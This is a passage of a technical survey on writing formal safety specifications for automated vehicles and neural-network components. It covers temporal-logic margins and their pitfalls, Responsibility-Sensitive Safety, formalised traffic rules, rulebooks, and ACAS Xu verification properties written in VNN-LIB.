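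Developers also train networks to reach a high margin. The kinks are a problem here too, because the minimum depends on a single moment and small improvements at other moments don't change it. *LogiC-Diff* (2026), a method for repairing the signals that enter and leave the learned part of a system, trains with a smooth approximation of the margin. Other methods restrict the language. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025) excludes "until", "or" and nested temporal operators, because it must convert each formula into constraints on the controller. Both requirements for the braking car contain an implication, and therefore an "or", so an engineer would have to rewrite them for this method.

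A high margin on the training runs does not prove anything about other runs. *Clustering-based Recurrent Neural Network Controller synthesis under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) describes one design with a backup policy for when the trained controller fails to produce a trajectory that satisfies the formula.

The third use is monitoring, or evaluating the formula on recorded or current driving. *FixDrive* (2025) checks simulated drives against the traffic laws of China and Singapore, expressed in a language derived from STL. Margins also let an engineer see a fleet's usual gap shrink from 7 metres to 5.5 before any car breaks the requirement.

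### Where the margin misleads

The margin compares a speed with a distance, so it depends on the units chosen. The requirement v > 0 → d > 5 means "not moving, or far enough away", so its margin at each moment is the larger of −v and d − 5. Suppose the car creeps forward at 0.5 m/s with a gap of 4 metres. Then −v is −0.5 and d − 5 is −1, so the margin is −0.5, a speed. If the engineer records speed in km/h, −v becomes −1.8 and the margin becomes −1, a distance, even though the car's behaviour is the same.

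This can mislead a search badly. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that must be going faster than 20 whenever its engine turns at more than 4000 revolutions per minute. At 3000 revolutions per minute and a speed of 10, the two numbers are 1000 and −10. The margin is the larger number, 1000, so changing the speed by a few units has no effect on it. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour would make the imbalance sixty times larger.

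One remedy is to scale each margin by the range of values it can take, as *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) does. In its example, a formula combines speed with engine revolutions, and a run has a margin of 45. That margin comes from the speed, where the highest possible margin is 50, so the run is far from failing, even though 45 would be close to failure on a scale of thousands of revolutions. Zhang and colleagues avoid combining the margins. Their program attacks one part of the formula at a time and learns by trial which part is more promising. In their experiments, changing the units made almost no difference to the results, and the program outperformed Breach, an established search tool.

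The margin also depends only on the worst moment. Four readings of 5.5 metres have the same margin as readings of 12, 8, 5.5 and 6 metres, though the first car followed too closely throughout. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) shows the same effect in a search for violations of limits on speed and engine revolutions. In the run it found, the car was over the speed limit after 20 seconds, but a single moment of excessive revolutions determined the margin. A search using an averaged measure found a run with more severe violations.

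For "eventually", the margin depends on the best moment, so it does not show how close the car came to missing a deadline. If the car brakes at 8 m/s², the margin of F_[0,0.5] (a ≤ −4) is 4 whether braking starts after 0.1 or 0.49 seconds. Donzé and Maler propose also measuring how far events could shift in time without changing the verdict. The car that brakes 0.4 seconds after the obstacle comes into range could start braking up to 0.1 seconds later and still meet the deadline. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (2015) instead adds averaged versions of the temporal operators to STL.

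Sampling causes a different error. Programs usually compute the margin from samples. *GradSTL* (2025), a method for training networks with STL constraints, does this. The gap could have dropped to 4 metres and recovered between the readings of 5.5 and 6 metres in the table, and the computed margin would still be 0.5.

Fainekos and Pappas derive conditions under which samples are enough. The main one is that, between samples, the signal cannot change by more than the margin. Suppose the gap never changes faster than 4 m/s. With one sample per second, some moments are half a second from the nearest sample, and the gap there could be 2 metres smaller than measured, so a margin of 0.5 metres is too small to rule out a violation. With ten samples per second, the possible difference falls to 0.2 metres, and the same margin would be enough. For formulas with deadlines, the samples must also be close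 enough together that some fall inside every interval.

### Formulas that hold for the wrong reason

Because an implication is true whenever its condition is false, a run in which the condition never occurs satisfies it. This is vacuous satisfaction. Suppose an engineer writes the braking deadline with the sensed distance d_s instead of the physical distance d, and the network fails to detect a parked lorry:

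| Time (s) | d (m) | d_s (m) | Brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 200 | off |
| 1 | 40 | 200 | off |
| 2 | 20 | 200 | off |
| 3 | 0 | 200 | off |

The condition ↑(d_s ≤ 40) never becomes true, so the formula holds even though the car drives into the lorry at full speed. The problem does not show in the margin, which is 160 if the condition is simply d_s ≤ 40.

Using the physical distance solves this case but not every case. If a test begins with the obstacle already 30 metres away, the distance never falls past 40 metres, so ↑(d ≤ 40) is never true. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos, 2016) provides algorithms that find vacuous runs. A simple check is to replace the required response with something impossible. If the trace still satisfies the formula, the verdict did not depend on the response,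 and the tester should not count the run as a pass.

A misplaced implication can also make a formula true of every trace. Dokhanchi and colleagues asked people to formalise a requirement on a vehicle's speed v: at some point within the first 30 seconds it must exceed 100, and it must then remain above that value for 20 seconds. One respondent with a background in logic wrote

F_[0,30] ( v > 100 → G_[0,20] (v > 100) )

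Every car satisfies this, even a parked one. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the implication is true at that moment because its condition is false. Otherwise, the speed stays above 100 for the first 20 seconds, and the implication is true at time 0. The correct formula has no implication: F_[0,30] G_[0,20] (v > 100).

The order of "always" and "eventually" is another source of mistakes. Take a car that a gust of crosswind has pushed off the centre of its lane, and let y be its distance from the centre in metres. The car should return to within 0.2 metres in at most 3 seconds and then stay there for 5 seconds. The formula for this is

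F_[0,3] G_[0,5] (|y| ≤ 0.2)

With the operators exchanged, G_[0,5] F_[0,3] (|y| ≤ 0.2) means that at every moment in the first 5 seconds, the car will be near the centre at some point within the next 3 seconds. A car that weaves 0.6 metres to either side and crosses the centre every 2 seconds satisfies this second formula but violates the first. Dokhanchi and colleagues call the first pattern stabilisation and the second oscillation. Oscillation is the right pattern for events that should keep recurring. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses it, without time limits, to require that a traffic light turns green again and again.

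### The car that never moves

A car parked 30 metres from an obstacle for an hour satisfies G (v > 0 → d > 5) with a margin of 25. Any car that drives closer than 30 metres has a lower margin, so a network trained only to maximise the margin would learn to stay parked. The deadline formula does not prevent this, because the obstacle never comes into range if the car starts more than 40 metres away and does not move.

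The specification therefore needs a requirement that the car makes progress. *Failure-Tolerant Contract-Based Design of an Automated Valet Parking System* (2021) states two properties in LTL: there is never a collision, and a car that remains free of failures is eventually returned to its customer. In STL the second kind of property can have a deadline. For the braking car one might write

G ( G_[0,10] (d > 60) → F_[0,10] (v ≥ 10) )

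If the 60 metres of road ahead stay clear for the next 10 seconds, the car must reach 10 m/s within that time. At an acceleration of 2 m/s², this takes 5 seconds from rest. The specification now forbids staying parked on an empty road but allows waiting behind a broken-down lorry.

The controller should not be able to make the condition false by its own choice. Here a controller can still avoid the requirement by stopping 50 metres behind a lorry parked at the roadside and waiting there indefinitely, even if there is room to pass. A requirement to reach the destination within 20 minutes would rule this out, but a car that meets a closed road would also violate that requirement.

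## Deciding what counts as unsafe when others share the road

A stationary car that another driver hits still satisfies the requirement G (v > 0 → d > 5), but a moving car violates it when somebody pulls into its lane 4 metres ahead, even though that car did nothing wrong. Choosing a different minimum distance doesn't help. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) describes a car on a busy motorway with other cars on all sides. Any of them could swerve into it, and it can do nothing to rule that out. A car could only obey a rule against ever being in that position by staying parked.

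A specification therefore has to state which dangerous situations count as violations by the automated car. Researchers decide this in several ways, which can be compared using the example of a vehicle cutting in at short range. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 20 m/s when a second car, travelling at 15 m/s, moves over from the lane on the right and is then 12 metres ahead. Both can brake at up to 8 m/s², and the automated car needs 0.5 seconds to respond.

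### States from which a collision is unavoidable

The most obvious unsafe states are those in which two vehicles touch, but by then it is too late to act. In the earlier braking model, a car at 20 m/s needs 33.3 metres to stop. If it is 30 metres from a stationary obstacle, it has not hit anything yet, but it will. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) defines the set of such states for aircraft flying near the ground:

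X_ICS = { x | every feasible path from x eventually enters a forbidden state }

For the car and the stationary obstacle, this is the set where 2Bd ≤ v², exactly the states that the safety proof's precondition excluded. *A Two-Stage Optimization-based Motion Planner for Safe Urban Driving* (2020) describes avoiding the set as an accepted definition of safety in motion planning.

With a moving obstacle, the set also depends on what the obstacle does next. Counting only braking at 8 m/s², the automated car needs these gaps to avoid the car that cuts in:

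| The other car then | Gap needed if braking starts at once (m) | Gap needed if braking starts after 0.5 s (m) |
|---|---|---|
| keeps its speed of 15 m/s | 1.6 | 4.1 |
| brakes at 8 m/s² | 10.9 | 20.9 |

With a gap of 12 metres and a response time of half a second, the collision can be avoided if the other driver keeps going, but not if that driver brakes hard. A short gap alone does not make a collision unavoidable. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) reports 108 cut-in tests of the Autoware driving software. In 82 of them the initial gap was below 2 metres, yet Autoware never ran into the back of the other vehicle.

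If the specification allows the other car to do anything physically possible, a cut-in can put the automated car into an inevitable collision state before it has done anything. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) gives the example of a vehicle that swerves so abruptly that every future path of the automated car ends in a collision. Under such a specification, neither "never enter an inevitable collision state" nor "never collide" can be guaranteed.

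Designers of planners respond by weakening the requirement. The two-stage planner limits the probability of colliding with other road users, based on their predicted positions, and replans frequently to keep those predictions up to date. The reachability study found that looking further ahead can make collisions less likely, but its backup safety controller then took over much more often. Neither approach determines which driver should have prevented a collision.

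### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed requiring that the car never causes an accident. Under their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), each driver has duties and is responsible for a collision if they breached a duty. RSS starts from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. A driver who allowed for every conceivable action of others could not drive at all, so RSS specifies the worst behaviour a driver has to expect from them.

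The first duty is to keep a safe distance from the car in front. In the worst case RSS considers, the front car brakes as hard as the model allows. The rear car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes, but only at the minimum rate it has committed to. Once the rear car is the faster of the two, the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. It is therefore enough to check that they have not touched at the start and do not touch when both are stationary. The required distance is

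d_min = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the response time, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration, b_r is its minimum braking, and b_f is the front car's maximum braking. The first three terms are the ones derived earlier for the stationary obstacle, and the last subtracts the distance the front car covers while stopping.

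Take both cars at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2, b_r = 4 and b_f = 8 m/s²:

| Part of the calculation | Distance (m) |
|---|---|
| Rear car during its response time: 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 10.25 |
| Rear car braking from 21 m/s: 21² / 8 | 55.1 |
| Front car braking from 20 m/s: 20² / 16 | 25.0 |
| Required gap: 10.25 + 55.1 − 25.0 | 40.4 |

When the gap falls below this distance, the rear car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² for half a second and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, as long as the front car brakes no harder than 8 m/s² and does not reverse.

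In the cut-in case the front car travels at only 15 m/s, so the required gap is 51.3 metres instead of 40.4, but the actual gap is 12 metres. The automated car is still not at fault under RSS, which treats a situation as dangerous only if the cars are too close both along the road and sideways. The distance that became too short last determines who has to respond. Before the lane change, the cars were already too close along the road but a safe distance apart sideways. The lane change made the sideways distance unsafe, so the required response is to stop moving sideways towards the other car. The automated car was not moving sideways, so only the driver who cut in broke a rule. If the same driver had cut in 60 metres ahead, the situation would not have been dangerous at first, and the automated car would have had to brake once the gap fell to 51.3 metres.

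RSS calculates the sideways distance in a similar way. It assumes that both cars accelerate towards each other during the response time and then brake sideways, leaving a small gap. Suppose the second car drifts over at 1 m/s, with sideways acceleration of 0.2 m/s² and sideways braking of 0.8 m/s². The required distance is then about 1.3 metres plus the small gap. Cars in neighbouring lanes are often not much further apart, so the lane change becomes dangerous soon after it begins.

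The automated car must still avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another. To decide whether it can, it assumes that the other car will keep its current acceleration. Here the automated car can respond after half a second and brake at 4 m/s². If it does, the gap falls to 6.4 metres, grows again, and is back at the RSS distance about 2.8 seconds after the cut-in. If the automated car does nothing, it hits the other car after 2.4 seconds, and both are responsible.

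### Objections to RSS, and IEEE 2846

The required distance depends heavily on the chosen numbers. Each row below changes one value in the calculation for two cars at 20 m/s:

| Change | Required gap (m) |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 45.4 |
| Front car may stop instantly | 65.4 |
| Rear car commits to at least 6 m/s² | 22.0 |
| Response takes 0.8 s | 50.0 |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the parameters trade caution against traffic flow. They want regulators to set the values, with different ones for wet roads, ice and automated cars. The formula also requires the front car's maximum braking to be at least as strong as the rear car's minimum. If the rear car's minimum is 8 m/s² and the front car's maximum is 4 m/s², the formula gives a required gap of zero, even though the rear car gets 1.9 metres closer before it has slowed to the front car's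 speed.

RSS requires little courtesy from drivers. A driver may merge and force the car behind to brake if the gap is long enough, and the car behind never has to make room in advance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that a car could hardly change lanes in dense traffic if it were never allowed to affect anyone else. They also show that duties of courtesy can conflict, since a car required to speed up for somebody approaching from behind might have to accelerate and brake at the same moment. Under RSS, a car works out its duties towards each other car separately and obeys the strictest limit on its acceleration. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts, so no proof can establish that the line in RSS is in the right place.

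RSS lets drivers assume that hidden cars travel at reasonable speeds and follow the rules. Otherwise, nobody could pull out of a side road next to a building, because a car might approach from behind it at any speed. But this assumption can make it unclear who is responsible for an accident. Suppose the car in front swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary car, which the driver behind then hits. The driver who swerved broke the rules but was not in the collision, and the driver behind was entitled to assume that the car in front was keeping its distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no collisions occur if everybody obeys the rules, even with hidden cars, but the proof does not cover this example because the driver who swerved broke them.

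The last objection matters most for cars with learned components. The distance rule uses the true gap and speeds, but the car has only sensed values. A late reading has the same effect as a slow response, so a sensing delay of 0.3 seconds raises the required gap from 40.4 to 50.0 metres. *Why Anticipatory Sensing Matters in Commercial ACC Systems under Cut-In Scenarios* (2024) simulated a high-risk cut-in ahead of a car with adaptive cruise control, which automatically regulates the car's speed and distance. With a sensing delay of 0.3 seconds, the car hit the other vehicle after about 5 seconds.

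Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent subsystems should detect every object. They calculate that validating the sensing would then take about 100,000 hours of recorded driving, instead of the billion hours a purely statistical argument would need. That saving depends on how independent the subsystems are, and fog can impair a camera and a laser sensor together. Later work, cited in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), adapts the model to uncertain perception.

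*Algorithmic Ethics* also criticised the RSS rules for not being written in a logic, which meant nobody could derive their consequences formally. Others have since partly addressed this. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X to prove that cars obeying the rules for motion along the road do not collide. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) used the RSS distance in STL formulas to define when a motorway scenario from that international standard is dangerous.

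The industry has standardised the practice of stating assumptions without adopting RSS as the only model. In April 2022, the engineering association IEEE published the standard IEEE 2846 (IEEE, 2022). For a set of scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that a developer's safety model must consider. According to the IEEE working group's scope statement, the standard does not cover errors of perception and prediction, and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A developer can therefore comply with it and still have the sensing problem described above.

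A status report from IEEE (2026) lists two additions to the standard. IEEE 3321, published in April 2025, explains how to apply it, including how to find values for the assumptions. Amendment 2846a, approved as a draft, covers further scenarios and road users, and IEEE planned to reissue it formally in the summer of 2026. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to choose the numbers, but the group's eight voting members are companies, among them Waymo, Zoox and Nvidia, and regulators attend occasionally as observers.

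### Traffic law in temporal logic

Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff object that the RSS rules have no legal basis. The duty of care is a legal principle, but it contains no formula for a following distance. A specification could instead start from the traffic code, which drivers must obey anyway, but traffic codes are vague. In *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff note that the Vienna Convention, the treaty behind many national codes, requires a safe distance without clearly defining it.

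Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, suggest that traffic rules are vague because courts have to be able to decide cases with little evidence. An automated car records its surroundings, so precise rules become practical. The researchers collected rules for German motorways from the traffic code, the Vienna Convention and court decisions. Before writing any formulas, they restated each rule in precise everyday language so that lawyers could check it.

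One rule concerns the distance to the vehicle ahead. As *SanDRA* (2025) translates it, the distance must "generally" be "large enough" to stop safely even if that vehicle "brakes suddenly". In slightly simplified notation, the formula is

G ( same lane ∧ ahead ∧ ¬O_[0,3] (cut-in begins) → d > d_safe )

The operator O looks backwards, so O_[0,3] means "at some moment in the last 3 seconds". A vehicle begins to cut in when it first overlaps the automated car's lane while heading towards it. For the next 3 seconds the distance requirement does not apply to that vehicle. The safe distance is

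d_safe = v_r t + v_r² / (2b_r) − v_f² / (2b_f)

where t is the reaction time and the other symbols have the same meanings as before, except that b_r is now the rear car's full braking. Turning the legal words into this formula took four numbers:

| Words in the law | What the formula needs | Value |
|---|---|---|
| "brakes suddenly" | braking of the vehicle ahead | 10.5 m/s² |
| able to stop safely | braking of the automated car | 10 m/s² |
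| able to stop safely | reaction time | 0.3 s |
| "generally" | time allowed to restore the gap after a cut-in | 3 s |

("Generally" leaves room for exceptions, and the one for cut-ins is the exception the researchers wrote in.)

With both cars at 20 m/s, the safe distance is about 7 metres, compared with 40.4 under RSS with the example parameters. Most of the difference comes from the assumed braking, since putting the RSS values of 4 and 8 m/s² into this formula gives 31 metres. A car that could only brake at 8 m/s² would need 12 metres, so it could obey the 7-metre rule and still hit the car in front. The law does not specify which of these distances to use. When Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues applied their rules to recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, only 63% kept the safe distance, even with the permissive values that give the 7-metre distance.

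In the cut-in case, d_safe is 15.3 metres and the gap is 12 metres, but the exception applies. If the automated car responds after half a second and brakes at 4 m/s², it complies again after about 1.6 seconds, well within the 3 seconds allowed. A companion rule forbids abrupt braking without reason, but a gap below the safe distance counts as a reason. If the car doesn't brake at all, it hits the other car after 2.4 seconds, while the exception still applies. A recording that ends at the impact therefore satisfies the distance rule. The rule needs a second requirement, such as the RSS duty to avoid an accident where possible.

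Researchers usually begin by formalising part of a traffic code because formalising all of it takes so much work, according to *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025). Motorway and intersection rules are among the parts already formalised. Recent projects try to speed up the translation. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) converts traffic rules into Prolog, a logic programming language, and *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving* (2026) derives requirements for particular driving scenarios from legal texts. *SanDRA* uses the finished formulas to check driving decisions proposed by a language model, because a model given the rules in its instructions may misinterpret them. Somebody still has to decide what "large enough" means in metres.

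### Ordered rules

Suppose the driver who cut in brakes at 8 m/s² as soon as the car is in the lane. The automated car brakes equally hard half a second later and hits the other car at a closing speed of 9 m/s. If it did not brake, the closing speed would be almost 15 m/s. RSS requires an evasive manoeuvre only if one exists that avoids the collision, so once it is too late for that, RSS no longer distinguishes between these outcomes. The distance rule doesn't either, because it is still suspended.

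Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, developed a method for such cases at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company. In a rulebook, each rule is a function that scores every possible outcome. The score is zero if the outcome obeys the rule and higher for more serious breaches. For a speed limit, the score could be the time spent above the limit. For collisions with people, it could be the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so braking would improve the score even when the car can't avoid the impact.

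The rulebook also ranks the rules. Outcome A is at least as good as outcome B if, for every rule that A breaks more seriously than B, there is a higher-ranked rule that B breaks more seriously than A. The rulebook doesn't forbid any outcome outright, because the car has to do something even when every option is bad.

Suppose the automated car could still steer clear to the left, across a solid line. The table ranks three rules from left to right, most important first. The collision columns give closing speeds in m/s, and the last column gives seconds spent across the line. The 2 m/s is an assumed speed for a sideways scrape.

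| Manoeuvre | Collision at fault | Collision caused by others | Crossing the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Steer left, lane empty | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Steer left, lane occupied | 2 | 0 | 1 |

If the left lane is empty, the car crosses the line. If the lane is occupied, the car stays where it is and accepts the heavier impact, because crossing would cause a scrape that was its own fault. With a single rule for all collisions, regardless of fault, it would choose the scrape. In an experiment with an unavoidable collision, Censi and colleagues found that the planned path depended on whether at-fault collisions ranked above others.

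Censi and colleagues say that ranking collisions by fault fully captures Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). But applying the ranking requires a definition of fault, which the distances and duties of RSS provide. A strict ranking also allows no trade-offs, so the slightest scrape for which the car is at fault counts as worse than a fatal collision caused by somebody else. An engineer who finds this unacceptable can put a rule against harming people above both collision rules. Censi and colleagues would ideally leave such priorities to national regulation based on public debate.

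A rulebook does not have to rank every pair of rules. It can leave the developer to decide, for example, whether staying in the lane matters more than keeping well clear of an obstacle. Engineers can also extend a shared international rulebook for one country. Censi and colleagues prove that adding a priority, combining rules of equal rank or adding a new rule at the bottom never reverses a strict preference that the rulebook already established, though adding a new rule higher up could.

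Current work combines rulebooks with temporal logic. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) plans paths under ranked rules written in STL, where a lower-ranked rule matters only when paths tie on the higher-ranked ones. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) extends ordered preferences to several vehicles that respond to each other, and uses satisfaction margins to turn legal rules into numbers. It does not reward a vehicle for maximizing its margin over a legal requirement, so the vehicle can choose the faster of two lawful paths instead of staying parked to keep a larger margin.

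Checking a car against a rulebook takes more information than checking it against an STL formula. The record of one run shows how seriously the car broke each rule, but an inspector also has to know which other manoeuvres were possible. For example, crossing a solid line was the right choice if the alternative was a collision, but not if the car could have braked in time.

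## Writing the input-output specification for the learned component

The requirements so far apply to a whole vehicle in traffic. A team that trains or buys a network also needs a requirement on the network alone, which the team can check without building the vehicle. Most networks in control loops compute a function f, so the same input x always gives the same output f(x). A run of such a network is a single input-output pair, and the specification defines which pairs are acceptable.

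Seshia and colleagues collected the forms that these specifications take. The table shows five of them.

| Form | Formula | Example | Runs compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition and postcondition | ∀x. P(x) ⇒ Q(x, f(x)) | If the obstacle is too close, the network chooses to brake | one |
| Local perturbation robustness | ∀δ. μ(δ) < β ⇒ f(x₀ + δ) ∉ T(x₀) | Slight noise does not change the answer for this photograph of a stop sign | one |
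| Global perturbation robustness | ∀x, x′. μ(x − x′) < β ⇒ f(x) ≈ f(x′) | Any two similar images give similar distances | two |
| Monotonicity | ∀x, x′. x ≼ x′ ⇒ f(x) ≼ f(x′) | The further right the wind has pushed the car, the further left the network steers | two |
| Semantic invariance | ∀x, x′. x ~ x′ ⇒ f(x) = f(x′) | A car remains a car when it appears further left in the picture | two |

Here μ measures the size of a change, and β is the limit on that size. T(x₀) is the set of wrong answers for the input x₀, ≈ means "close enough", ≼ is an ordering, and ~ means that two inputs differ only in ways that should not matter.

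### Forms that concern one run

A precondition and postcondition suit a network whose inputs have a physical meaning. Suppose a network replaces the control software of the braking car. It receives the distance d and the speed v and gives a score to braking and another to accelerating. In the earlier model, the car may accelerate only if the condition ψ holds, so the network's specification is

∀d, v. 2Bd ≤ v² + (A + B)(Aε² + 2vε) ⇒ brake(d, v) > accelerate(d, v)

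At 20 m/s, with the earlier constants, the network must select braking at every distance up to 36.0 metres. Beyond that distance the formula does not constrain its output, so a network that always brakes also satisfies the specification.

Local perturbation robustness suits inputs without such a meaning, especially images. If someone labels a photograph x₀ "stop sign", the network must give the same answer for all images close to x₀. The usual measure of closeness, μ, is the largest change to any single colour value. On a scale from 0 to 255, a limit of 2/255 lets each value move up or down by at most two steps.

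The same property can also be used to measure how robust the network is at that photograph. Instead of fixing β, a program searches for the smallest change that leads to a wrong answer, and the size of that change is the measure of robustness.

### Forms that compare two runs

Global robustness, monotonicity and invariance are hyperproperties, and a network that always gives the same output satisfies all three. A specification that uses them therefore also needs at least one property that specifies what some of the outputs should be.

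Global robustness is unsuitable for a classifier if ≈ means "the same class". Any image can be turned into any other through a series of tiny changes, so if no tiny change may alter the answer, the classifier must put every image in the same class. Global robustness is a sensible requirement for a network that outputs a quantity. For example, a specification might require that two images differing by at most 2/255 in each value give distances within half a metre of each other.

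Monotonicity is useful when the exact output is unknown but people agree on which way it should change as an input changes. Seshia and colleagues give the example of a network that decides on loans. If it accepts one applicant, it should also accept another who has a higher income and is otherwise the same. The ordering ≼ should include the condition that the inputs are otherwise the same. In the crosswind example, a car 0.5 metres to the right of the centre that is already heading back may need less steering than one 0.3 metres to the right, so the ordering should compare only cars with the same heading and speed.

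Which semantic invariances to require depends on the task. A network that reports whether a picture contains a car should give the same answer when the car appears larger or smaller. This requirement would be a mistake for a network that estimates the car's distance, because its apparent size is one of the main clues to distance.

### A property of an aircraft collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers originally stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. This raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware, so they explored neural networks as a replacement. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) checked 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each has six hidden layers with 300 nodes in total. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice (five possibilities)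 and the time until the two aircraft are no longer vertically separated (nine values from 0 to 100 seconds).

Each network receives five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading relative to the own aircraft, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns a score for each of five options, which are "clear of conflict", weak left turn, weak right turn, strong left turn and strong right turn. The option with the lowest score is the advice.

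Property 3 of the ten that Katz and colleagues wrote down concerns an intruder directly ahead and approaching. Its precondition is:

| Input | Bounds |
|---|---|
| Distance | 1500 to 1800 feet (457 to 549 metres) |
| Direction of the intruder | −0.06 to 0.06 radians (within 3.4° of straight ahead) |
| Heading of the intruder | at least 3.10 radians (almost exactly opposite) |
| Own speed | at least 980 feet per second |
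| Intruder's speed | at least 960 feet per second |

The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. It applies to 42 of the 45 networks. The other three are used when the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will stay vertically separated for at least another minute. In that case, "clear of conflict" may well be the right advice.

The bounds show how little the property covers. At these speeds the aircraft pass each other in less than a second, and even a strong turn, at 3 degrees per second, would move the own aircraft sideways by only about 7 metres in that time. The property checks that the advice is consistent in this region, but not whether the network warns early enough, which depends on its advice at larger distances. The bound on the heading is also one-sided. Angles run from −π to π, so a heading of −3.12 radians is just as close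 to head-on as 3.12, but the property excludes it.

### The same property in VNN-LIB

Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues (2023), in *Standardization of Neural Networks Verification*, proposed VNN-LIB as a common format for such properties, because the lack of one made it hard to share benchmarks and reproduce results. Its first version is a small part of SMT-LIB, an established input language for logic solvers. In physical units, and with an upper limit of 1200 feet per second taken from other properties in the set, property 3 looks like this:

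```
(declare-const X_0 Real)   ; distance
(declare-const X_1 Real)   ; direction of the intruder
(declare-const X_2 Real)   ; heading of the intruder
(declare-const X_3 Real)   ; own speed
(declare-const X_4 Real)   ; intruder's speed
(declare-const Y_0 Real)   ; score of "clear of conflict"
(declare-const Y_1 Real)   ; Y_1 to Y_4: scores of the turns
(declare-const Y_2 Real)
(declare-const Y_3 Real)
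(declare-const Y_4 Real)

(assert (>= X_0 1500.0))
(assert (<= X_0 1800.0))
(assert (>= X_1 -0.06))
(assert (<= X_1 0.06))
(assert (>= X_2 3.10))
(assert (<= X_2 3.141592))
(assert (>= X_3 980.0))
(assert (<= X_3 1200.0))
(assert (>= X_4 960.0))
(assert (<= X_4 1200.0))

(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_2))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_3))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_4))
```

The last four lines state the opposite of the requirement because a VNN-LIB file describes a counterexample. Here, a counterexample is an input within the bounds for which "clear of conflict" has the lowest score. If a tool returns "unsat", no such input exists and the property holds. If it returns "sat", it also provides an input that violates the property. An engineer who wrote the requirement itself into the file would misinterpret both results.

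For some properties, the counterexample condition needs an `or`. Property 5 requires "strong right" to have the lowest score when an intruder is near and approaching from the left. The network violates this if any of the other four scores is lower, so the file joins four comparisons with `or`.

Developers often rescale a network's inputs before training. The bounds in the file must then use the same scale, so a distance such as 1500 feet appears as a number that readers won't recognise. Some tools let engineers write specifications in a higher-level language. CAISAR, a verification platform, generates VNN-LIB from such specifications. The compiler for Vehicle, a specification language whose tutorial uses ACAS Xu, rejects a property that refers to a sixth input of a network with only five.

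The first version of VNN-LIB could not apply a network twice in one property, so it could not directly express monotonicity or global robustness. It also lacked sines and cosines, and even sums of inputs and outputs. Engineers worked around this by moving part of the property into the network. In a benchmark on power grids, for example, extra layers after the trained network compute how much its output violates the physical constraints. The file only limits that number, so someone who reads only the file cannot see the requirement. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) defines a new version that allows several networks, several applications of one network, and conditions on hidden layers. It also gives the language a formal grammar and a defined meaning, which the first version lacked.

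### What the checks found

Katz and colleagues proved property 3 for all 42 networks it applied to, in just under eight hours of computing. Five other properties also held wherever they applied. Property 1 held for 41 networks, and the tool timed out on the other four. It also timed out on property 7, which covers a very large range of inputs, and found a counterexample to property 8.

Property 2 requires that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is far away and much slower. It failed on 35 of the 36 networks to which it applied. The researchers later decided that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, even for a distant intruder. The error was therefore in the specification, which was precise enough for the check to expose it.

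### What tools can check in 2026

The ACAS Xu properties are still part of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for tools that verify neural networks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe this year's edition, with 30 benchmarks, 553 networks and 3,618 separate problems. A selection shows the range:

| Property | Parameters in the network | Inputs |
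|---|---|---|
| Stability of a drone's controller | 275 | 6 |
| Advice in ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 |
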